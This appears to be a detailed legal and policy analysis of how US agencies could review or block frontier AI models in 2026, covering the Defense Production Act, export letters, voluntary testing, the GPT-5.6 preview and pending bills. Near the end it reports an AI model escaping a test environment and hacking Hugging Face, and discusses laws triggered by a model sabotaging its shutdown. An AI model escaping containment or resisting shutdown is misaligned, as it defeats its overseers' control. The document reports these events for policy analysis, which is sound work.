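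Title I is a closer case. Rozenshtein notes that Congress plainly meant it to let the president direct parts of the economy, so a court could hardly treat every compulsory order as a surprise. A rated order for an existing service would be safe. Allocating chips only to developers that pass safety tests would be much riskier, because the Act's allocation language is broad but doesn't mention licensing a technology. Rozenshtein argues that a demand becomes harder to defend the further it gets from priority access to existing products.

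The government's best reply to a major questions challenge is that the doctrine should not apply to national security. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in a 2025 opinion that the Supreme Court had not applied it to national security or foreign policy. That argument might help a president who needed a particular model during a war, but it would help less with a permanent system for checking commercial chatbots, even if some of them could be misused to attack the country. The doctrine's scope is also uncertain, since only three justices relied on it in the 2026 tariff decision.

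### Is the Act still in force?

The Act's main powers expired on 30 September 2025, during a budget dispute, and Congress restored them in November. According to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, agencies could not issue new rated contracts during the lapse, but they could arguably place new rated orders under existing rated contracts.

Congress has since extended the Act three times:

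| Law | New expiry date |
| --- | --- |
| Funding law, November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| Annual defence authorisation act, December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Stopgap funding law, September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) and its February 2026 update document the first two extensions. The third, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), changes a date and leaves the Act's powers unchanged. The stopgap bill became law on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. As of early December 2026, the Act is in force, but most of it will expire within days unless Congress extends it again.

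A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031. Under the bill, the president would need a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency to use the priority power in Title I. The bill would also raise the maximum fine for refusing to answer a section 705 inquiry from $10,000 to $100,000. It would create a subcommittee to study how AI and other technologies affect national defence, but would not give the subcommittee power to approve models. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. In June, Representative Warren Davidson also offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Davidson, 2026, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*).

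It is unclear whether BIS could send a developer a survey after the Act expired. By its terms, the survey power in section 705 lasts for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect. But the clause that sets the expiry date exempts only four sections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), and section 705 is not among them. A developer could therefore reasonably argue that the power had ended. Section 708 is one of the four, so the government could still approve a voluntary agreement between developers after its powers to compel them had lapsed.

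## Voluntary review backed by government pressure

Federal officials already test some frontier models before release with the developers' consent, without using the Defense Production Act or any other power to compel them. Developers have their own reasons to agree, but they also know what the government can do to a company that displeases it. In June 2026, about two weeks after Commerce's export letter took two Anthropic models offline, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 model, and OpenAI complied.

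### Testing agreements with CAISI

In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting and left out some frontier developers. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

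Under an agreement like this, the developer gives CAISI's staff access to a model before its public release. They might test how well it can break into computer systems, then discuss the results with the developer. CAISI cannot order a fix or delay the release, so if the tests go badly, the developer decides what to do.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a second kind of review, run mainly by security agencies. It works in four steps:

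1. Several agencies develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at hacking, and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

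The order puts no duty on developers, although some trade coverage describes this review as a legal requirement. It calls the framework voluntary, and its deadlines all fall on federal agencies. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order invokes no statute that could support such a requirement.

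The disclaimer protects developers less than it seems to. It limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. The order therefore did not stop Commerce from sending Anthropic its export letter ten days later. Section 5 also rules out any right enforceable in court, so a developer that felt forced into the review could not sue the government for ignoring the disclaimer.

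The 30-day limit applies only to the time before trusted partners get the model. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have it before the public does, and Just Security warns that the government and a developer could keep a model within that group indefinitely.

The review is narrow because the order defines covered models by their "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, notes that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency, the NSA, instead of a civilian regulator. The NSA employs some of the government's best hackers, which is a good reason to involve it. But the Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA director helps set the standard and then applies it, with no outside expert to catch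 mistakes.

### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready before the agencies had finished the framework. The company had been showing the model to officials for about a month when two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked it to limit the launch to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

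On 26 June OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the government's role more mildly, saying the company had "shared" the partners' participation with officials.

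OpenAI did not think the model had reached the company's "critical" level for hacking. In its tests, the most capable version found flaws in Chromium and Firefox but did not turn them into a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI conceded that such tests can't capture every way people might use a model, so officials had a reasonable case for checking further. The company agreed to the limited preview as the best route to a wide release within weeks, but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

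CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The company said government leaders had given it a green light, according to Fortune (2026). A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

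Sam Altman said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks but did not say what they were. The review may well have made GPT-5.6 safer, but the public cannot judge by how much.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, but decided not to publish it. An official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026) that the framework being unclassified did not mean the government would broadcast it to everyone. Officials presented the document to companies at a meeting on 4 August but did not let anyone scan or photograph it. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies present agreed to this arrangement, while smaller developers had to guess what the document contained.

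People briefed on the meeting described the main terms to Axios. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national-security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several offices take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

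Test results from a nearly finished model apply to the version people will use, but testing at that stage comes too late for dangers that arise during training, such as theft of the weights.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, although nobody can recall one after its release. Officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding these models, according to the Daily Signal. A month later, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the framework.

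### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a further set of promises with President Trump. The accord covers the companies' own controls, audits and board oversight. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes the obligation as moral and the controls as voluntary. The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the White House announced some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

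| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to watch for safety problems in its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical controls on its models |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt baseline rules that these controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is keeping its promises |

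The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord is therefore broader than the June order in one respect, because it covers what a model might do unprompted as well as what a hacker might do with it. But each company writes its own standards and chooses its own auditor, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not a signatory.

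A company that broke these promises would face little direct legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a business that deceives consumers, and shareholders in a listed company such as Nvidia can sue over misleading statements, but either would have to prove much more than a missed deadline. A company may worry more about annoying the officials who run the accord. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the president's AI task force, wrote the Pentagon memo that justified designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

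### Whether this amounts to licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that voluntary review backed by government pressure amounts to licensing. The think tank accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but in its view the government now determines what standards new models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. It sees the export letter to Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, and points out that OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later.

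The article also describes a risk of favouritism. Under secret rules, for example, an administration could name one political party's national committee a trusted partner and exclude the other's. The article offers no evidence that this has happened, but no public rule would prevent it.

Adam Conner, who wrote that article, makes a similar case in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), written for Lawfare, so the two pieces should not count as independent support. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), which comes from a different political direction, argued on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview that a supposedly voluntary testing programme had become involuntary preapproval.

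They are right about how the process felt to OpenAI in June. But a licence is a legal requirement, and OpenAI would have broken no law by releasing GPT-5.6 to Americans that day. The release would still have been risky, because Commerce could have sent OpenAI an export letter too. In some ways this arrangement is worse for a developer than a licensing system, which would normally come with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

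One argument for the voluntary approach is that it is faster. Commerce proposed two rules under President Biden's 2023 AI order and had finished neither when Trump revoked the order almost 15 months after Biden issued it, while the 2026 framework took 60 days. Cooperation also helps the testers, because a company that sends engineers to explain its model is more useful to them than one that answers only what the law requires.

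Ball and Frazier argued in May that developers would accept two or three weeks of testing by CAISI because none of them wants to be blamed for a wave of cyberattacks after skipping the tests. If the tests revealed a serious danger, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, could use an existing emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and others prepare. Neither the testing nor the use of the fund would need a new statute.

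The GPT-5.6 preview lasted about as long as they had suggested. But they wanted CAISI to use objective, publicly disclosed tests, whereas the order created classified tests under the NSA. Their argument is a good one for voluntary testing but a much weaker one for keeping the rules secret.

It is unclear whether the system would survive a developer refusing review. A source told Axios, for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that it relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The most careful developers probably need such pressure least, and a reckless one with no federal business may not care about the government's favor.

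### When pressure becomes coercion

Officials may ask a company for something and argue for it, but they may not use threats to suppress speech that they could not lawfully ban. The Supreme Court drew this line in *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, thanking him in advance for his cooperation and reminding him that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited to ask how he had responded, and the distributor stopped selling the books. The commission had no power to punish anyone, but the Court held that its "thinly veiled threats" amounted to unconstitutional censorship.

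The Court unanimously applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's insurance regulator, had privately told executives at Lloyd's that she would be lenient about unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held that this, if true, was unlawful coercion. Lower courts commonly consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned any consequences.

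Based on what is publicly known, the GPT-5.6 request would be a fairly weak case. The two White House offices that made it do not regulate OpenAI, no one has reported that they mentioned a penalty, and OpenAI publicly called it a request. But Commerce had just shown that it could take a rival's models offline, and a judge would consider that. An email linking the request to Commerce's action would make the case much stronger.

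A challenger would also have to show that the government was suppressing speech. Both precedents concerned books or advocacy that officials disliked, whereas the White House was worried about hacking. Courts have not decided how far releasing a model counts as speech. The claim would be much stronger if officials had asked OpenAI to change the model's answers about politics. A written request would also make the claim easier to bring, since secret talks leave a challenger with little to quote.

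### Who could challenge a request

A company that challenges government pressure on grounds other than the First Amendment usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires a final agency action. An informal request rarely qualifies. In *Reliable Automatic Sprinkler Co. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2003), officials had sent a company a letter saying that they intended to find its fire sprinklers hazardous and asking it to take voluntary corrective action. The D.C. Circuit held that the company could not yet sue because the commission had not reached a final decision and its letter imposed no legal duty, even if it harmed the company's business.

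The request to OpenAI has the same problem and a second one. The president is not an "agency" under the Act, and offices that only advise the president may not be either. CAISI is part of an agency, but its test reports have no legal consequences because they bind nobody.

The NSA director's designation of a covered model looks more like a final decision, because it is a formal judgement by a named official. But under the June order it leads only to an invitation to share the model, so a court would probably find that it changes nobody's rights. That could change if another rule gave the designation legal effect, for example if agencies refused to buy any covered model that had not gone through the review.

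A developer that has agreed to a review also has little reason to sue. OpenAI got its public release in 13 days, sooner than most courts would have ruled. A lawsuit could have damaged its relations with a government that buys its products, controls its exports and decides on permits for its data centres. OpenAI's agreement to the review would also make it harder to prove that the government caused its losses.

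Publishers sued in *Bantam Books*, and the NRA sued in *Vullo*, over government pressure that other businesses had given in to. The closest equivalent here would be a software company that wanted GPT-5.6 in June and was not among the 20 or so that got it. It would have to show that the government, not OpenAI, had shut it out. Social media users failed on a similar point in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts. OpenAI's public statement that it was acting at the government's request would make the government's responsibility easier to prove.

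The excluded company would still have to identify a legal right that the government had violated, and wanting to buy a product is not enough. Once OpenAI released the model to everyone, a court would probably dismiss the case as moot unless the company could show that it was likely to be excluded again.

### Whether an agreement makes a model federal

A CAISI testing agreement almost certainly does not turn the release of a private model into a major federal action, because CAISI can't stop the developer from releasing it. CAISI's decision to run some tests is federal, but it has almost no effect on air, land or water.

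GPT-5.6 is a harder case because the government may have approved each early customer. If officials could actually veto those customers, they had more control over the launch than over the construction of the Everglades detention centre. But courts usually ask what an agency has the legal power to prevent, and the White House has already taken a position on that by insisting that companies make the decision.

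A challenger's evidence that officials controlled the release would also be evidence of a licensing system that no statute authorises. The natural remedy would be to order the officials to stop, rather than to let them continue after a proper environmental study. A voluntary arrangement is therefore a poor way to trigger NEPA, even when the government applies considerable pressure.

### What a public process would add

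The government could publish the rules without revealing how the NSA tests models. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), which identifies what is missing from the current review, gives the example of encryption exports. For decades the government published the key lengths that triggered controls while keeping its methods secret.

| Question | Position in 2026 | What De Mooy proposes |
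| --- | --- | --- |
| Which models are covered? | The threshold is classified | A public screen that lets developers predict the answer |
| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model, with no limit after that | A maximum period, after which the developer may release |
| Who gets early access? | The selection criteria are unpublished | Published criteria |
| What if the developer disagrees? | The order provides no appeal | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority |
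| What does the public learn? | The framework is unpublished | Yearly figures on reviews, and prompt notice of any restriction |

The right to release a model when the review period ends would probably make the most difference. Officials who wanted a longer delay would have to name a legal power and give reasons, which a court could examine. The right would also remove much of the uncertainty that made OpenAI's position in June awkward.

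The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. Some work closely with the agencies that run the review, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

Developers can design around a published threshold, and a company may share less about its model's weaknesses if it expects a summary to become public. These are reasons to keep particular findings confidential, but they don't justify hiding the length or outcome of reviews.

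The White House could adopt most of these proposals now by publishing the framework and amending it. It could also let a developer appeal to a different official. But an executive order cannot give the White House the power to refuse a release, and without that power an appeal would concern only a recommendation.

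## Testing every hook on one developer

*Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports that President Trump says the government can already rein in dangerous AI with the Defense Production Act and existing national-security laws, while experts warn that nobody has tested such tools on frontier models. Their reach would depend a lot on the developer, so it helps to test every hook on the same developer.

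The developer in this example is invented. These are the facts:

- It earns $20 billion a year, including $200 million (1 per cent) from federal contracts and $8 billion (40 per cent) from abroad.
- It owns its data centre, which stands on private land and needed no federal permit.
- It is about to start a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations.
- It sells hosted access from servers in the United States and keeps the weights to itself.
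- A quarter of its research staff are foreign nationals. None is a permanent resident or refugee, so export law treats them all as foreign persons.

### Nine hooks and five questions

Under the law as it stood in early December 2026, the answers are:

| Hook | Is there a discretionary decision? | Can the agency refuse or set terms? | Does it come early enough? | Can the developer decline? | May officials ask about model risks? |
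| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal computing | No, the developer has not applied | Only if it applies | Only if it applies | Yes, at no cost | Yes, by agreement |
| Federal land, permits or loans | No, it has not applied | Only if it applies | Only if it applies | Yes, at no cost | About theft of weights, on a lease; otherwise doubtful |
| Federal contracts | Yes | Yes | After training | Yes, for 1% of revenue | Yes, about the model the agency buys |
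| Export licence for weights | Yes, once Commerce requires a licence | Yes | Possibly during training | Yes, by keeping foreign researchers away from the weights | Yes |
| Export licence for hosted access | Doubtful, since use may not be an export | Yes, if it is an export | After training | Yes, for at least 40% of revenue | Yes |
| Cloud rules | No, it rents nothing | No | No | They do not reach it | No |
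| DPA survey | Only a decision to ask | No | Yes | No | Yes, about results it already has |
| DPA priority order | Yes | It can put federal work first, but not block a release | After training | No | Doubtful |
| Voluntary review | None that binds anyone | No | Before release | Yes, in law | Yes, mainly about hacking |

Federal computing, federal land and the cloud rules would not trigger review, because the developer is not asking for anything. NEPA would not apply either, although an opponent of the data centre might argue that $200 million is more than the "minimal Federal funding" mentioned in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, which contains NEPA's definitions. The money pays for a service that agencies use, not for the building, and no agency can control what the developer builds.

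The DPA survey is the only hook that officials can use before training starts and that the developer can't lawfully refuse. The findings in U.S. Congress' *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) mention preparing for "natural or man-caused disasters, or acts of terrorism", which helps to justify questions about attacks on a power grid. According to Lawfare, President Biden's use of the Act for AI reporting also makes it harder to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all, but it doesn't make every demand lawful. The survey's weakness is that it gives officials nothing to approve. They may also lose the power to conduct it if Congress lets the Act lapse on 11 December.

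The two export rows matter most financially. The planned run is three times the size at which the 2025 rule would have controlled a closed model's weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes that the rule would have required a licence for every destination. Commerce has since deleted that entry, so to control the weights now, it would have to write a new rule or send this developer a letter.

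Even then, a control on weights alone would not affect the developer's foreign revenue, because its servers are in the United States and foreign customers get "access to capability rather than possession of technology", in Reddie's phrase. The unsettled legal question that matters most to this developer is whether hosted access is an export. If it is, Commerce has power over $8 billion of sales, rather than just the working arrangements of some researchers.

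The Remote Access Security Act might settle how far Commerce's power over remote access to AI models extends. The bill is mainly about Chinese companies renting American chips, but *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, says it could also affect how Commerce interprets that power.

### What it costs to say no

The developer loses nothing by declining federal computing, because it doesn't use any. Giving up its federal contracts would cost $200 million a year, which is less than four days' revenue.

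Whether $200 million is enough to make the developer accept testing depends on how long the tests delay a release. If the new model would add 10 per cent to revenue, or about $5.5 million a day, the contracts would offset about 36 days of delay. If it would add 20 per cent, they would offset about 18. These estimates ignore costs and assume that the developer loses the sales for good, but they suggest that a contract can make up for the sales lost during a few weeks of testing, but not during an open-ended review.

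Declining an export licence for hosted access would cost the invented developer at least $8 billion a year. The loss could be larger, because a developer that can't identify foreign users may have to switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June. An 18-day shutdown like Anthropic's would cost the developer about $395 million if it affected only foreign revenue, and about $986 million if it affected all revenue. Both shutdown figures are upper limits because they assume that customers stop paying on the first day and have no older model to fall back on.

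If Commerce controlled only the weights, a quarter of the research staff could no longer handle the model they were helping to build. Some could move to work that doesn't need the weights, such as preparing data or testing the model through the interface customers use. But the testing option also depends on hosted access not being an export.

Refusing to answer a DPA survey is a crime, so a company that means to obey the law has to answer, even though the maximum fine is only about 16 seconds of its revenue.

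On paper, refusing voluntary review costs nothing, but in practice the developer has to guess whether Commerce would respond with an export letter. Under the earlier assumption that the new model adds $5.5 million a day, agreeing to a review that delays it by 13 days, as the GPT-5.6 preview did, costs about $71 million. Refusing costs up to $986 million if a letter follows and takes everything offline for 18 days. On those numbers, the developer should agree if it thinks the chance of a letter is above roughly 7 per cent, or about 17 per cent for a 30-day review. If a letter would cost only half as much, both percentages double.

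So a fairly small risk of an export letter can be enough to get a developer to agree to voluntary review, even if the developer doesn't believe the letter would survive in court. Commerce can also get commitments this way that an export licence would not cover. According to Axios, its letter of 26 June recorded that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not explain what that meant.

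### Changing one fact at a time

**The developer leases federal land.** Suppose it puts its next data centre on an Energy Department site. Almost every column in the land row changes, because an official must decide whether to grant the lease, can refuse, and can write testing into the lease before any training happens there. NEPA would probably also require an environmental review, but only of the building and its power supply. If the developer declined the testing terms, it would have to use its second-best site. If that site would open a year later, the delay could easily cost the developer more than its federal contracts are worth.

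The lease would not affect the run about to start in the existing data centre. It would cover later models, but only if the department asked for testing before it signed. If the department had already signed a lease without testing terms, it would have to wait until the developer wanted something else, such as more land. The other rows do not change.

**If the developer publishes the weights**, both export hooks become weaker, especially the one on weights, because of the exclusion for published software. But if the developer's licence lets users download the weights and not pass them on, Commerce could argue that the weights are still controlled.

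Commerce could also narrow the exclusion, as it has for encryption software. A more useful precedent is the rule in the eCFR that keeps controls on certain files for making firearms even after people post them online. Like a dangerous model's weights, those files let the recipient produce something harmful. Until Commerce writes a similar rule for weights, a developer can escape much of an export requirement by publishing the weights first.

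Publication would also let CAISI download and test the model without a contract or the developer's consent, but the public would already have it. The contracts would give the government somewhat less leverage, since an agency could run the model on its own computers or buy hosted access from other companies. The DPA survey would be unaffected until the day of release, and would be the best remaining way for officials to learn about the model in advance. The White House's voluntary framework leaves out open-weight models.

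**It serves only US persons in the United States and employs only US persons.** Both export rows now fail at the first question because the developer exports nothing. It gave up $8 billion and had to replace a quarter of its researchers, so few companies would do this just to avoid a review, though one that had never sold abroad could do it cheaply.

Annual revenue falls to $12 billion, which raises the federal share only to 1.7 per cent. Voluntary review also gets weaker, since an export letter would no longer put any sales at risk. The DPA is then the only source of compulsory powers, and officials can't use its survey to keep the model from an American who wants to misuse it.

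**It rents all its computing power.** The answers in the cloud row stay the same, because the developer is still an American company renting in the United States. The November 2026 rule does not cover such a customer, and the warning to cloud providers in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* concerned customers based in countries not on an approved list.

The DPA row improves slightly, because BIS could also survey the cloud provider and compare its records with the developer's answers. A provider would notice a booking large enough for this run. But if the developer divided the work equally between four providers, each would see 0.75 × 10²⁶ operations, below the old reporting threshold of 10²⁶, and BIS would have to add up the bookings itself. Training one model across four companies' data centres is awkward, but a developer with a strong reason to hide a run might try it.

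Renting computing power abroad would change more. To train in Malaysia, for example, the developer would have to create or copy the weights there. If Commerce required a licence for that export, it could question the developer before training began, much earlier than it could act on sales to foreign customers.

### A survey and a contract clause together

An obvious plan is to combine the DPA survey, which comes early, with a contract, which can require tests. BIS would survey the developer before the training run starts. Answers like those the Biden administration required would show CAISI roughly when to expect the finished model and which dangers the developer had already tested for. An agency that wants to buy the model would then make CAISI's tests a condition of the contract.

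The two hooks complement each other. Without the BIS survey, the purchasing agency would learn about the model only when it went on sale. The agency could require a new test, which BIS probably couldn't do through a survey. Officials would still have to determine whether BIS may share confidential survey answers with the agency and CAISI. If not, the agency could ask for the same information in its tender.

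The General Services Administration could impose the testing duty through a clause it has already drafted on data protection, but it would have to add the tests. In June 2026 it revised the draft, dropping both the licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and the ban on refusals based on a vendor's own policies, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

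It would also need to examine protections for contractors. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists a trade-secrets exception to the documentation duties, and a requirement to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause. Both are reasonable in an ordinary software contract, but a frontier model's developer might use the exception to withhold details of its training, and could keep selling the model to everyone else while it fixed a failed test.

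The revised clause covers contractors that use language models in federal work as well as those that supply them. If a testing duty also covered both groups, the developer would have more to lose by refusing the tests. Suppose it earns another $1 billion a year from contractors' federal work. Refusing would then put $1.2 billion at risk, or 6 per cent of its revenue. That is six times its direct federal sales but still much less than its foreign revenue.

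Suppose the survey and CAISI's tests both reveal a serious danger, and the agency refuses to buy. The developer can still lawfully release the model to the public the next day. It loses $200 million in federal sales, or $1.2 billion under the wider clause, and gains $2 billion if the model adds 10 per cent to revenue.

The developer could also drop the contracts as soon as it expected a bad result, which would end the testing and leave only the survey. Or it could use the model only internally, to speed up its own research. The agency would then have nothing to buy, so the clause would never apply. BIS would know the model existed and could ask how the developer was guarding it, but could not make the developer stop using it.

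Adding an export letter would give officials some power to delay release, at least for foreign access. It would also revive the dispute about hosted access, and it would not work if the developer operated only in the United States. Officials would need Congress to give them the power to hold back a release to Americans, because none of the nine hooks clearly provides it.

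## Writing the trigger into a statute

Congress could give officials that power by requiring developers to have their models reviewed whether or not the developers want anything from the government, much as it requires listed companies to have their accounts audited. This would avoid the gap in the old gene-splicing rules, which applied only to institutions that took federal grants.

Three basic designs are available, and they differ most in what happens when no official acts:

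- With a licence, the developer has to wait for an official to approve the model, so inaction keeps the model off the market.
- With a duty to be assessed, the statute orders the developer to hire an outside assessor. No official decides anything about the model, and a developer that has complied can release it.
- With a power to block, the developer can release the model unless an official or a judge stops it.

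### Licences

The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill from Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders, has the clearest licensing requirement. Developers would need credentials from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). The department's secretary would define "advanced" and have complete access to developers' computers and buildings. The worst offenders could face 20 years in prison.

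A permit to train comes early enough to deal with theft of the weights or misuse inside the company, but officials would be judging a model that doesn't exist yet. They could check the company's security and testing plans, and would need to make a second decision once the model was finished.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, resembles a licensing law but has no approval step. A developer could not release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless it took part in an Energy Department testing programme and gave the department whatever it needed, which could include the model's weights. The department would report on the model's risks, but a developer that cooperated could release the model even if the department found it dangerous. The bill sets no deadline for the tests,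 so officials could hold up a release by asking for more material.

The bill's minimum fine is $1 million a day. The hypothetical developer's new model is assumed to add about $5.5 million a day in revenue, so the developer could profit from breaking the law unless a court imposed a fine much larger than the minimum.

### Duties to be assessed

The main bill before Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four cosponsors on 23 July, seven weeks after a longer discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

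Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Each would have to hire an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would examine how the company manages catastrophic risks, including risks from models it uses only internally, and report to the company and Commerce at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to tell the assessor how it planned to fix any problems.

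The assessor holds the licence, and no model needs the assessor's approval, so a developer could train and release a model between two reports. If the assessor decided that a new model had made its own earlier findings wrong, it would have to send a supplementary report within seven days of that decision, but the public might already be using the model by then.

The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lets Commerce raise that threshold but not lower it. The ban on lowering it is a serious flaw, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal uses a threshold one-tenth as high, according to Quartz (2026).

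OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes turning today's voluntary testing into a legal duty triggered by a planned public release. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes. The developer would then publish the findings and its response, and decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a deadline set by Congress, the developer could release the model without penalty.

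### Powers to block a release

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Broadly, this means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An assessor that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.

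The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply only after an incident such as a model sabotaging a shutdown or causing at least ten deaths. The homeland security secretary could then order the company to restrict the model or shut it down. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill's Democratic sponsor, argues that no current law guarantees developers can shut their systems down.

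That is a useful safeguard, but it would not lead to a review before release. The bill also covers only technology that a company offers to others, so a developer could avoid it by keeping a model for internal use. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* reports that the bill arrived in the same week that an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The bill might not cover even that incident, because it excludes incidents during "structured testing", though lawyers could argue over whether the test ended when the model escaped.

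Anthropic has made three proposals in six months, and they differ on who could block a model:

- In June, Dario Amodei asked for a system like the one for aircraft. Third parties would test models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that presented "unacceptable risks", according to Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The essay sets no deadline and leaves open whether an agency or private bodies would do the testing. The accompanying framework would tie fines to global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, which would avoid the problem of fines that are cheaper than compliance.
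- In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would need no licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrode state laws.
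- On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that government be able to block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself.

The November wait would begin with internal use, which no existing trigger for review can stop. But Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a poor reception for these ideas outside Anthropic.

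| Proposal | What triggers it | Who decides | Time limits | Court review | Status |
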